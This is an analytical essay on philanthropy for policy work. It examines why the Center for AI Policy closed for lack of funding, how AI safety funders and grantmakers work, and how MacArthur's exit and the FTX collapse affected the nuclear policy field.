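Some policy work produces results only if a political opening comes. In spring 2023, warnings from prominent figures in AI alarmed Congress. Green-Lowe argues that the field wasted this chance because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor advocates to promote one, and he wanted CAIP to be ready for the next. If the chance of such an opening were 10% each year, even an excellent group would have an 81% chance of seeing none in its first two years and a 59% chance of seeing none in five. A funder who demanded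 results after two years would close about four out of five excellent groups. However, always accepting "we are preparing" as an answer could mean supporting a useless group indefinitely.

Funders therefore rely on indirect signs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, including the applicant's plan for having an effect, track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks. It weighed them "holistically", without a fixed formula.

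Simple cost ratios don't help much. Green-Lowe put CAIP's total cost at about $2 million, which comes to roughly $4,900 for each congressional meeting, or $667,000 for each accepted edit. The same work seems fairly cheap by the first measure and expensive by the second, and neither figure shows whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

### What the group did

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Green-Lowe, a lawyer with a background in product safety and regulatory compliance, joined as legislative director and later took over the organisation. Much of the founding team left soon after the first professional staff arrived that winter. The group had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, peaked at ten in January 2025, and averaged about six.

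CAIP's main product was a model law. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to pay for independent audits, and a small government office could block a system if it found the audit inadequate. It also covered liability, monitoring of AI chips and emergency powers. CAIP published the law in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors and less on officials, which it hoped Republicans would prefer.

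CAIP reported 406 meetings with congressional staff, 20 events and 46 mentions in the mainstream media. It also held a day of demonstrations at which 14 university teams showed congressional staff what could go wrong with AI. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. At about 50 meetings a quarter, that is plausible if he meant a few dozen key staff, but not if he meant someone in each of the 535 members' offices.

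The three accepted edits included changes to strengthen a safety office and to protect safety officials' funding, but none of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is fair, since very little else passed either. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only organisation listed as endorsing one that would have spent $5 million on better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A supporter could call this evidence that CAIP did work nobody else would do, although that bill also failed.

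The former employee, who still thought the work was worthwhile, admitted that the staff didn't really know how much impact they had had.

### How the money ran out

Raising money was easy for the Center for AI Policy in 2024. According to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Recruiting a new employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took about one. He hired suitable people as quickly as he could find them. In 2025, the group's funding fell by more than half.

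In his appeal that May, Green-Lowe put the minimum budget for the existing team at about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month. More than 90% of that went on salaries and health insurance. CAIP had about $150,000 in cash, enough to operate until the end of the month and then pay for unused holiday and an orderly closure. Green-Lowe named no overall target, but at that rate, keeping the team from June to December would have cost about $930,000.

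He listed five places the money might come from.

| Possible source | When CAIP might hear or receive money | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants | Decision in June | Very competitive |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Payment in September or October | It was limiting its grants to 501(c)(4)s |
| Siegel Foundation | Late 2025 | It had not yet agreed to accept an application |
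| A private donor | Unknown | The pledge was for a new 501(c)(3) partner, which was waiting for the IRS |
| Manifund | Unknown | The application was for one project, on chemical and biological risks |

Green-Lowe thought that even good results from all five would barely cover the year. Timing was also a problem. Operating from June through September would have cost about $530,000, so an SFF grant could not have saved the full team unless someone else had first paid four months of salaries.

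Green-Lowe also argued that CAIP had no good way to cut costs. Its two lobbyists already covered all of Congress, and they needed policy experts and organisers to support them. CAIP had offered lower salaries in 2024, but the candidates it attracted tended to have "serious and obvious problems".

By May, cuts would have come too late. If CAIP had halved its staff and costs then, $150,000 would have lasted a little over two months instead of one. If it had stayed at five people from January, without its last few hires, it would have saved about $267,000 by the end of April. It could then have operated until early November on the money it had, long enough to receive an SFF grant if it won one. This assumes that a smaller group would have raised the same amount.

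No new funder came forward in time. Kraus announced in the group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the group was closing for lack of funding. In their last normal week, staff finished an estimate of what the model law would cost government and industry. Kraus left open the possibility that new donations would revive the group.

### The group's own mistakes

The former employee at first assumed that funders were opposed to advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of these people thought its biggest mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees were in jobs that didn't suit them, and the group lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A restructuring solved only part of the problem. Staff also disagreed about the group's direction, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. Nobody the former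 employee spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

Open Philanthropy's refusal letter is consistent with this account. In it, the funder praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills, and found its lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. It also said that an ordinary charity could do the things CAIP was good at, such as developing detailed proposals. If this is accurate, it is a good argument, because money that can pay for unlimited lobbying is scarce and a funder will want to spend it on people who are especially good at lobbying.

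The timing also suggests that something specific to CAIP or its competitors mattered. Funders' professional backgrounds and general attitudes to advocacy can't have changed much between 2024 and 2025, but CAIP's income halved. Perhaps the funders had learned more about the group. A group can also lose funding without getting any worse if competition for donors increases. Open Philanthropy mentioned that several other advocacy organisations were now doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them.

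Still, the refusals are weaker evidence against CAIP than their number suggests. Green-Lowe had asked eight organisations and individuals for money without success, and some of them told him they had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good opportunity. One SFF evaluator admitted that they mainly deferred to people in Washington. If eight funders consult the same three insiders, their refusals are closer to three opinions than eight. Some of those insiders may also work for groups that want the same grants.

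Some of the funders' complaints also conflicted. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, worried that CAIP was blurring the distinction between the danger of extinction and the everyday unreliability of AI. Yet Green-Lowe had found that congressional staff responded to talk of a pause on superintelligence with blank stares. If CAIP had moved its message closer to what this manager wanted, it might have been less effective in the meetings by which other funders were judging it.

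### Why funders set a higher bar for lobbying

A funding bar is the expected value a proposal must reach before a funder will pay for it. Open Philanthropy told the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) that its bar for 501(c)(4)s was "especially high", partly because of their less favourable tax treatment and partly because of "heightened sensitivities".

Bad advocacy can do more damage than bad research, which mostly wastes money. Advocates might make AI safety look like one party's cause, leading the other party to oppose it. They might also help pass a flawed law, which would probably stay in force because Congress rarely repeals laws.

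A funder's choice between research and advocacy can depend on a fairly small probability of harm that nobody knows how to measure. Suppose a research project has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 5. An advocacy project with the same budget has a 30% chance of doing 30 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 9 − 2 = 7, so the funder should prefer it. If the chance of harm is 20%, the two projects are equally good. If it is 30%, the research is clearly better.

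A funder who supports many groups also has a reason to be more cautious than any one of them. If a clumsy lobbyist annoys a senator's office, the staff there may be less willing to listen to the next group, and the funder may be paying for that group too.

Some funders also worry that weak groups use up legislators' attention. The former employee replied that one group's work can create interest for other groups. For example, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, attended CAIP's demonstrations and has since gone to other AI safety events. This is one case, and Foster may have been interested already. Green-Lowe's own estimate gives some support to the funders' worry. He thought the average congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he is right, one half-hour meeting with a weak group could use up all of that time.

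The best reply to the fear of polarisation is that politicians will fight over AI whether or not safety groups lobby them, so the question is whether careful advocates make the fight worse. CAIP built relationships with politicians' offices in both parties, and its supporters suggested that a law could include an expiry date if people feared locking in mistakes. These are reasons to think CAIP was less risky than a typical protest group, but they don't show that it was effective enough to fund. The funders never said how risky they had assumed it was.

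### Whether funders are biased towards research

Green-Lowe believes the problem goes well beyond his own group. He thinks the field already has about a dozen good policy ideas that nobody is turning into bills, so paying for more ideas achieves little. Researchers can make advocates more effective, but they can't replace them.

He and his former colleague support this with three figures, all of which they produced themselves.

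| Figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance | Green-Lowe's estimate of full-time posts | It depends on who counts as an advocate |
| Under 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy | The former employee's review of published grants, adjusted for unpublished ones | Funders often don't publish political grants |
| Four academics for every advocacy expert among grantmakers | Green-Lowe's classification of staff at the main funders | A rejected applicant decided who belonged in which group |

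The first figure depends heavily on who counts as an advocate. CAIP had two lobbyists and two posts for organising supporters and allies. The rest of the staff wrote reports, dealt with the press, raised money or ran the office, so CAIP could count as ten advocates or as four. The former employee thought five researchers per advocate was more realistic than three, which suggests that even people on the same side of the argument count differently.

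It is also unclear what the ratio of research to lobbying should be. One good study of how to audit AI models could give several lobbying groups enough material for a year, or it could go unread because nobody is available to take it to Congress. The ratio alone doesn't show which happens more often.

The 3% figure is a rough guess. The former employee looked through published grants, without adding everything up, and estimated that less than 2% of the money went to lobbying groups. Allowing for unpublished grants, they were 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field's funding suggested 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%.

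Total AI safety spending is just as uncertain. The former employee put it at between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million. Taking 2.5% of that best guess gives $20 million, enough to fund about twelve groups of CAIP's size. The full ranges give anywhere from $4 million to $300 million.

The percentage also compares lobbying with all AI safety work, including technical research on AI models. If a quarter of the $800 million went to policy work, the same $20 million would be 10% of policy spending. The figure leaves out think tanks that brief legislators without lobbying in the legal sense. Lobbying probably does receive a small share of the money, but "under 3%" sounds far more exact than it is.

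The third figure is the weakest evidence of bias. If funders hired at random from a field with three researchers for every advocate, 75% of the people they hired from these two groups would be researchers. Green-Lowe's four-to-one ratio means that 80% are, so funders seem to hire researchers at about the expected rate. The researchers they hire may still favour research once they are in the job, because they understand it better and know the people who do it.

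In a related count, Green-Lowe used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to examine AI grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He found essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He was not a neutral observer, since the first four had refused to fund CAIP. But he sent the five funders a draft, and reported that their corrections did not change his main point.

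The record of grants is mixed. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that works on a broad range of AI policy. SFF supported CAIP and several other advocacy groups, including Encode, which started as a youth movement. The former employee found no 501(c)(4) grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and none on Longview's public list, though Longview doesn't seem to publish most of its grants. A preference for research could well explain why the field has so few lobbying groups, but it doesn't explain as well why CAIP closed when others survived.

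### Scores, targets and feedback

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring rules. He had spent five years at an organisation that ran grant rounds for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. For example, applicants could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Everyone could see the final scores.

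The AI funders gave him much less. Longview told him that CAIP was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Macroscopic wrote only that it had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant. Green-Lowe said that if he had known in 2023 what funders expected, he might have turned the job down or changed the group's work.

One grantmaker replied that groups would exploit explicit targets. If meetings earned points, a group could arrange hundreds with junior staff who have no influence. Green-Lowe responded by proposing additional points for the quality of the meetings. That would help, but someone would have to judge the quality, so the decision would again rest on opinion.

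Many public grant programmes use formal criteria, so a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund overstated the case in doubting that any functional fund had them. The fund does score applications numerically. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. At one point the average had to exceed 2.9, up from an earlier threshold of between 2.0 and 2.5. This gives the fund a clear cut-off but doesn't show applicants how to improve their scores.

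Another of its managers had once proposed a common unit, the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided such estimates were too hard to get right and funders mostly had to rely on their judgement. Green-Lowe thought even an order-of-magnitude estimate would be useful.

Estimating micro-dooms averted would be useful only if projects differed enormously. If a funder estimates that one group will avert 100 micro-dooms and another 300, and each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the plausible ranges are 10 to 1,000 and 30 to 3,000. These overlap so much that the funder would be unwise to choose between the groups on that basis.

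Lobbying has no measure as good as counting the apartments built in a year. A scoring system probably couldn't have settled whether CAIP deserved its $1.6 million, but a funder can explain its doubts without one. If Open Philanthropy had told CAIP in mid-2024 that it doubted the group's political skills, Green-Lowe could have hired differently, or at least more slowly. A paragraph of honest criticism some months before a decision would take a funder perhaps an hour, and could keep a small group from hiring staff it won't be able to pay.

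### Whether evaluators are scarcer than money

Funders give so little feedback partly because there are few grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) is the most prominent argument that there is a shortage. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote it to recruit staff. He expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

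80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says the field needs dozens more grantmakers. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving in 2026, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full time. He recalled seeing plausible proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

Small groups lose most from such a shortage. Suppose an evaluator has 1,200 hours a year for assessing grants and each takes 40 hours, so she can assess 30. If the average grant is $1 million, she can assess $30 million in grants a year, but if it is $50,000, she can assess only $1.5 million. A funder with too few evaluators will therefore be tempted to favour large groups. It could also save time by making longer grants, since a three-year grant needs one assessment instead of the three needed for annual grants.

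Some readers of Muehlhauser's post were unconvinced, including Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF. He named five established organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also wrote that SFF's temporary evaluators allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so either the job is fairly easy or SFF is doing harm. In reply, Muehlhauser gave three possible reasons for a funding gap, only the last of which is a shortage of evaluators: the organisation wanted money from other donors, the extra spending fell below Coefficient Giving's bar, or the request was still in the queue.

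Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 made grants, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation employs ten people, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure, because much of a grantmaker's job is finding people to start new organisations.

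This is probably the main disagreement. Coefficient Giving has moved its staff towards identifying gaps and recruiting founders, and it closed an open call to make time for this. The work takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. Aaron Scher, who also commented on the post, pointed out that the case for more grantmakers depends on how well this approach works, and said he had seen little evidence either way. Muehlhauser reported strong success but gave few details.

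Coefficient Giving later told unsuccessful candidates that more than 1,500 people had applied, according to a rejection email that one of them posted. This suggests that the shortage depends partly on how high Coefficient Giving sets its standards for staff. It doesn't disprove the shortage, because many applicants may have been unsuitable and new staff need managers.

Funders could also investigate less. If quick decisions produce grants that are 20% worse, but careful ones take a year longer, quick decisions are better when a year's delay reduces a grant's value by more than 20%. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years should think a year's delay does reduce it by that much. Hazell wrote in June 2026 that the field's investigations were already less rigorous than a year before. The case for quick decisions is weaker for new lobbying groups, because a hasty grant to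 one can do harm as well as waste money.

Another proposal, from *What's wrong with grantmaking*, is that some people should decide which projects the field needs, so that grantmakers only have to judge whether an applicant can carry one out. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, and the writer doesn't have to run the project. Dividing the work this way could save evaluators' time, but it would push policy groups further towards projects designed by others, and it offers little to a group that needs core support.

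A shortage of evaluators does not explain CAIP's closure very well. Open Philanthropy had exchanged information with the group for months before refusing to fund it, and the former employee knew of no funder that had rejected CAIP without at least a brief look. The shortage may help explain why funders relied on what others in Washington said and wrote such short letters.

Money may have become less scarce since then. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the AI company Anthropic has gone public, which should leave some of its employees with a lot more to give away. Lobbying groups can still be short of money, because many donors keep their charitable money in foundations or accounts that can't easily support a 501(c)(4).

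### Grassroots groups and CAIP's successors

Today, the groups that organise the public complain most about money. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on November 25, surveys these groups. Vael Gates, who compiled the survey with an anonymous co-author, thinks they are very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, and that grassroots work is arguably the field's most underfunded area given its urgency. Gates also argues that groups that are always short of money become too timid to act when they have the chance.

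Most of the groups wrote their own entries, and nobody independently checked the claims. Gates used to work full time in grassroots advocacy and founded one such group, Humans in Control. The survey is therefore good evidence of what these groups want but weak evidence that they deserve it. A group that had plenty of money, or had already closed for lack of it, would also have had less reason to take part.

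The groups work in different ways. Humans in Control plans to send volunteers to presidential primary events to ask candidates of all parties what they would do about AI, according to *Announcing Humans in Control*. The group talks about jobs, data centres and child safety as well as catastrophic risks. PauseAI US has more than 15 local groups and lobbies for a global treaty against building superintelligent AI. Stop AI blocks doors, and police arrested three of its protesters at OpenAI's offices in February 2025. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes Stop AI's attitude to the rest of the AI safety field as extremely adversarial. PauseAI says Stop AI's founders set it up because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law.

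Some of these groups give funders more reason to fear polarisation than others, but even sympathetic people disagree about which. One commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024* thought PauseAI was likely to do more harm than good, especially its American branch. Small donors have particular trouble choosing. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* favoured giving to lobbying groups but said it was hard to tell which of them most needed the money.

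The main argument for paying for this work is that politicians listen to voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. CAIP had reached a similar view by the end. Congressional offices kept asking its lobbyists which part of the public they represented, and it was building a network of students at 25 colleges when it closed.

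Several organisations now do parts of what CAIP did. When the former employee reviewed the field in 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team in Washington. The AI Policy Network lobbied Congress about advanced AI and national security, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund concentrated on the security of AI chips, and the Secure AI Project worked on state laws. None of them was both developing a federal law as strong as CAIP's and openly presenting it as protection against catastrophe. PauseAI US was just as open about the danger but was asking for a ban.

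Since then, much more money has gone into elections. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage the regulation of AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the super PAC was in serious trouble, and political committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. These committees can help elect people who want to regulate AI, but someone still has to meet the new members' staff and help them write the bills. CAIP's staff left a package of internal documents for any group that wants to do this work, and Green-Lowe offered to return if someone would pay for it.

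## What happens when a major funder leaves

The Center for AI Policy lost its income because funders preferred other groups. An organisation can also lose its income when a donor stops funding its whole field, however good its own work has been. This happened in nuclear policy in February 2021, when the MacArthur Foundation told its grantees that it would leave the field, which it had funded for about four decades.

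The MacArthur Foundation set up a programme on peace and security in 1984. It went on to make nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Its grantees contributed many of the ideas behind the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which led to the dismantling of thousands of nuclear weapons.

### How much of the field's money came from MacArthur

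MacArthur estimated that it gave about 45% of the philanthropic money for civil-society work on nuclear issues. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* repeats that figure and adds a higher one for 2018. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives a lower figure. Alexandra Toma led the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors that keeps a database of grants.

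| Estimate | Total for the field | MacArthur's share | Implied giving by MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur's evaluators | $81 million | 45% | $36 million |
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9 million | 54% | $28 million |
| Toma, yearly average for 2014 to 2020 | $47 million | 32% | $15 million |

MacArthur awarded $100.8 million between October 2014 and June 2020, or about $17.5 million a year, so the first two rows can't describe a typical year. They are probably high because databases often count a three-year grant in full in the year the funder awards it, which inflates the total for a year with many renewals. The money that organisations had to replace was probably closer to a third of the field's income than half.

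### A goal with a deadline

Julia Stasch, who became MacArthur's president in 2014, inherited 18 programmes and wanted fewer. She concentrated much of the money on four "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with very ambitious goals. The nuclear Big Bet aimed to end production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that countries need for weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur hoped for a more stable system of treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

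This looked less far-fetched in 2015 than it does now. Several countries had given up some or all of their material during the Obama administration. The Trump administration then withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and two arms control treaties. MacArthur put more money into protecting the remaining agreements from 2017, but did not significantly change its approach or the results it expected.

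In *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), Gienapp, Chew and colleagues evaluated the programme for MacArthur using interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of debate in Congress. They found that grantees had produced credible proposals, got them to senior officials and kept unofficial talks going between hostile governments. They also linked grantees' work to a few specific decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and US research into running submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons.

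Most of the gains in the wider system of treaties, however, only slowed its decline. The system was considerably weaker in 2020 than when the programme began, and a proposed treaty to stop production of the materials had stalled. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from the grants to the 2025 or 2030 goals unless both world politics and MacArthur's strategy changed. They couldn't tell how much of the problem was due to the strategy and how much to the politics.

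In early 2021, MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions* that grantees were having a deep impact, but that the foundation could reach its goals only under the right political conditions. They expected the new Biden administration to improve those conditions, but not enough for the foundation to meet its deadline.

So the foundation left. But the next grant to a programme can still do good even if the programme is unlikely to reach its goal on time. Suppose $15 million a year buys a 1% chance of an agreement worth 1,000 units, plus smaller improvements worth 15 units. An evaluator wouldn't see a clear path to the agreement, yet the programme's expected value is 25 units a year. The foundation should continue unless the same money would do more than 25 units of good elsewhere. The evaluation didn't include that comparison, and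 MacArthur hasn't published one.

The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* similarly complained in 2021 that the board could have chosen another goal within nuclear policy if it thought its original one was out of reach. MacArthur had always meant the Big Bets to end, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the foundation closed this one earlier than planned and chose to leave nuclear policy altogether.

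Staff changes may also have mattered. John Palfrey succeeded Stasch in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder. Some people in the field believe that nobody left inside MacArthur had enough influence to defend the programme. This is hard to check from outside, but the loss of internal advocates is a common reason grantees lose a donor, and they can do very little about it.

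### What the grantees stood to lose

The Arms Control Association had a budget of $1.6 million and the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff. MacArthur gave it $400,000 a year in core support, a quarter of its income. Cutting staff in proportion to the loss of this grant would have eliminated nearly three posts.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, depended on MacArthur slightly more. John Tierney, the former congressman who directs the Center, told supporters in *‘A big blow’* (2021) that it would lose $335,000 a year from a budget of around $1.2 million. He described this as its largest grant and had no warning of the loss. MacArthur later gave the Center $300,000 of core support for one year.

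Both groups had other donors. Toma's map of the field's grants showed that some smaller organisations had few major funders besides MacArthur, and she urged new donors to look at those first. Some large think tanks also received a lot from MacArthur, but they could close a nuclear programme and carry on with other work.

### The final grants

The MacArthur Foundation spread its departure over almost three years and spent about $30 million on what it called a capstone. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of that spending. The evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024, roughly half from grantees and the rest outside experts and funders.

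| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Grantees | Evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Give flexible support to established organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

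The last row is the most relevant to salaries. The ten organisations received an average of $1.28 million each, and they particularly valued the freedom to decide how to spend it. All ten took steps to raise other money, and nearly half found at least some, which is a rather low success rate for well-known organisations with two or three years to look. Most still worried that they couldn't carry on as before, so "good progress" seems to describe their efforts more than their financial security.

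A flexible final grant lets a group decide how quickly to adjust to losing a funder. Suppose a funder that gives a group $400,000 a year leaves after a last grant of $800,000 in core support. The group could spend $400,000 in each of the next two years and then have to replace the full amount at once. Or it could spend $400,000, $267,000 and $133,000 over three years, and increase its income from other donors by about $133,000 each year, starting in the second. The second plan gives it an extra year to replace the full $400,000, but it needs its first new donor a year sooner. If the final grant were for a project, the donor's timetable would largely determine how quickly the group spent it.

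Some grantees were more inventive. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* (Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater) describes one that persuaded an individual donor to match its award, and another that proposed to endow a permanent fellowship. But endowments need a lot of money. At a 4% spending rate, $1 million would provide $40,000 a year, well short of a full salary in Washington.

MacArthur had funded 88 organisations by June 2020 and announced 42 final, or "capstone", grants, so at least 46 of those organisations got none, although MacArthur also gave some transitional funding for existing work. It planned to commit all the capstone money by the middle of 2022. A group that hoped for a grant and didn't get one might have had much less than three years to adjust.

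The money brought in fewer new organisations than the programme's aims might suggest. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* counts 94 recipients over the programme's life, only six more than the total in June 2020. The two counts may use different rules, but most of the final money seems to have gone to organisations that MacArthur already knew.

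MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from its beginning and be clear about it. MacArthur had described the Big Bet as temporary from the start, but Tierney said nobody he knew in the field had expected the foundation to leave.

### Whether the gap was really $5 million

In June 2022, Toma estimated that MacArthur's departure would reduce philanthropic funding for nuclear policy by about $5 million a year after 2023, from $47 million to $42 million, or about 11%. She subtracted MacArthur's $15 million and added $10 million that she expected from Longview Philanthropy, a new entrant.

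Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, who used to run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. But it had no fixed budget, and its announcement described grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially", a weaker commitment than $10 million a year. Much of the money was to come from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed five months after Toma's estimate. In December 2022, Longview changed its figure to "to be determined". It had only about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear policy in 2023.

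Replacing the $10 million with that figure raises the gap to $14.5 million a year, almost three times Toma's estimate. The field's total falls to $32.5 million, close to the figure of perhaps $30 million in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*. Toma had listed Longview's future budget among her main uncertainties, so the difference mainly shows the risk of counting a new donor's intentions as income, rather than a mistake in her reasoning.

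Funding may also have been falling before MacArthur left. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, lists yearly totals from the funders' database. They drop from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021, when MacArthur was still making grants. Multi-year awards exaggerate these swings, and funders may have reported some recent grants late. Still, the size of the earlier drop suggests that MacArthur's departure doesn't explain the whole decline.

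The largest new source of money is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) put the initial pledges at up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie, which was already one of the field's two main funders in MacArthur's time. If the other members spend their $6.2 million over the same two years, it comes to about $3.1 million a year. That is around a fifth of what MacArthur used to give, and some of it comes from donors who were already funding nuclear work.

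In its first round, the consortium could fund only a small part of the work it found promising. It awarded $5.4 million, while Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million. An evaluator may call a proposal promising and still reject it after a closer look, so the true shortage is smaller than $63 million. But even a quarter of that would exceed everything MacArthur gave in an average year.

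The new money also pays for different things. All 12 awards in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) are for named projects, such as a study of how to verify a ban on nuclear weapons in space. The awards range from $190,000 to $680,000, and many went to universities and large think tanks. Neither the Arms Control Association nor Tierney's Center received one.

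A project grant does not replace lost core support, even if it is the same size. Suppose a group loses $400,000 of core support and wins a $400,000 project grant that covers indirect costs at 15% of direct costs. Only about $52,000 of the grant can go towards management and the office. The rest pays for the project, which is probably not the work that the lost money supported.

Carnegie announced another $8.2 million for 20 organisations on the same day in January 2026. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, has joined the consortium, which invited a second round of proposals in spring 2026. The field has more donors working together than it did in 2023, but they have not replaced MacArthur's funding.

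### What happened to the organisations and their staff

Changes in staffing are harder to trace than changes in funding. Nobody seems to publish a count of jobs in nuclear policy, and an organisation that shrinks from twelve people to nine rarely announces it. Toma reported in 2022 that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, would soon merge. But MacArthur was still paying out its final grants then, so the merger is poor evidence of the effect of its exit.

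In early 2024, Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Inside Philanthropy that the exit "will prove and is proving disruptive". Tierney, by contrast, described the Center as very stable and said it would adjust. The Center was still publishing in November 2026. Most of the organisations that received flexible final grants felt anxious but hopeful, while a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis.

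This is milder than some predictions. Toma had expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Staff certainly left, but there is no good measure of how many, or of how many would have left anyway. And most of the people who answered reporters and evaluators were running organisations that had survived.

### When the money disappears overnight

The FTX Future Fund gave its grantees no notice before it collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues financed the fund to work on threats to humanity's future, including AI and pandemics. It launched in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. On November 10 its whole team resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

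When FTX went bankrupt, grantees who had hired people because of a pledge had to find the salaries elsewhere. Those who had already received their money could be asked to return it, because the managers of a bankrupt American company can try to recover gifts it made before it failed. Acting in good faith protects a charity less than it protects a supplier, since the charity gave nothing of comparable value in return. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

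Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month and has $1.2 million in the bank. A donor gave it $600,000 earlier in the year and has pledged another $600,000. Counting the pledge, the director thinks she can operate for 18 months. If the donor goes bankrupt, she loses the pledge and has enough for 12 months. If her lawyer then advises her to set aside the first $600,000 in case the creditors claim it, she has enough for six. The creditors could ask for all of that gift even though she has already spent part of it on salaries.

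Other donors had less to spare when these groups needed help. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for funding, but it also raised its bar for new grants, partly because much of the money it had expected others to spend was gone. A group with no connection to FTX could therefore be turned down for a grant it would have won a few months earlier.

Few nuclear policy groups had ever received money from FTX, but its collapse removed most of the funding that would have replaced MacArthur's. MacArthur's careful three-year exit helped these groups much less because FTX failed partway through it.

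### When a donor stays but narrows its interests

In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding several areas within its main causes, which include AI safety and biosecurity. Those areas had together received less than 5% of the foundation's annual grants, and it continued to fund the causes themselves.

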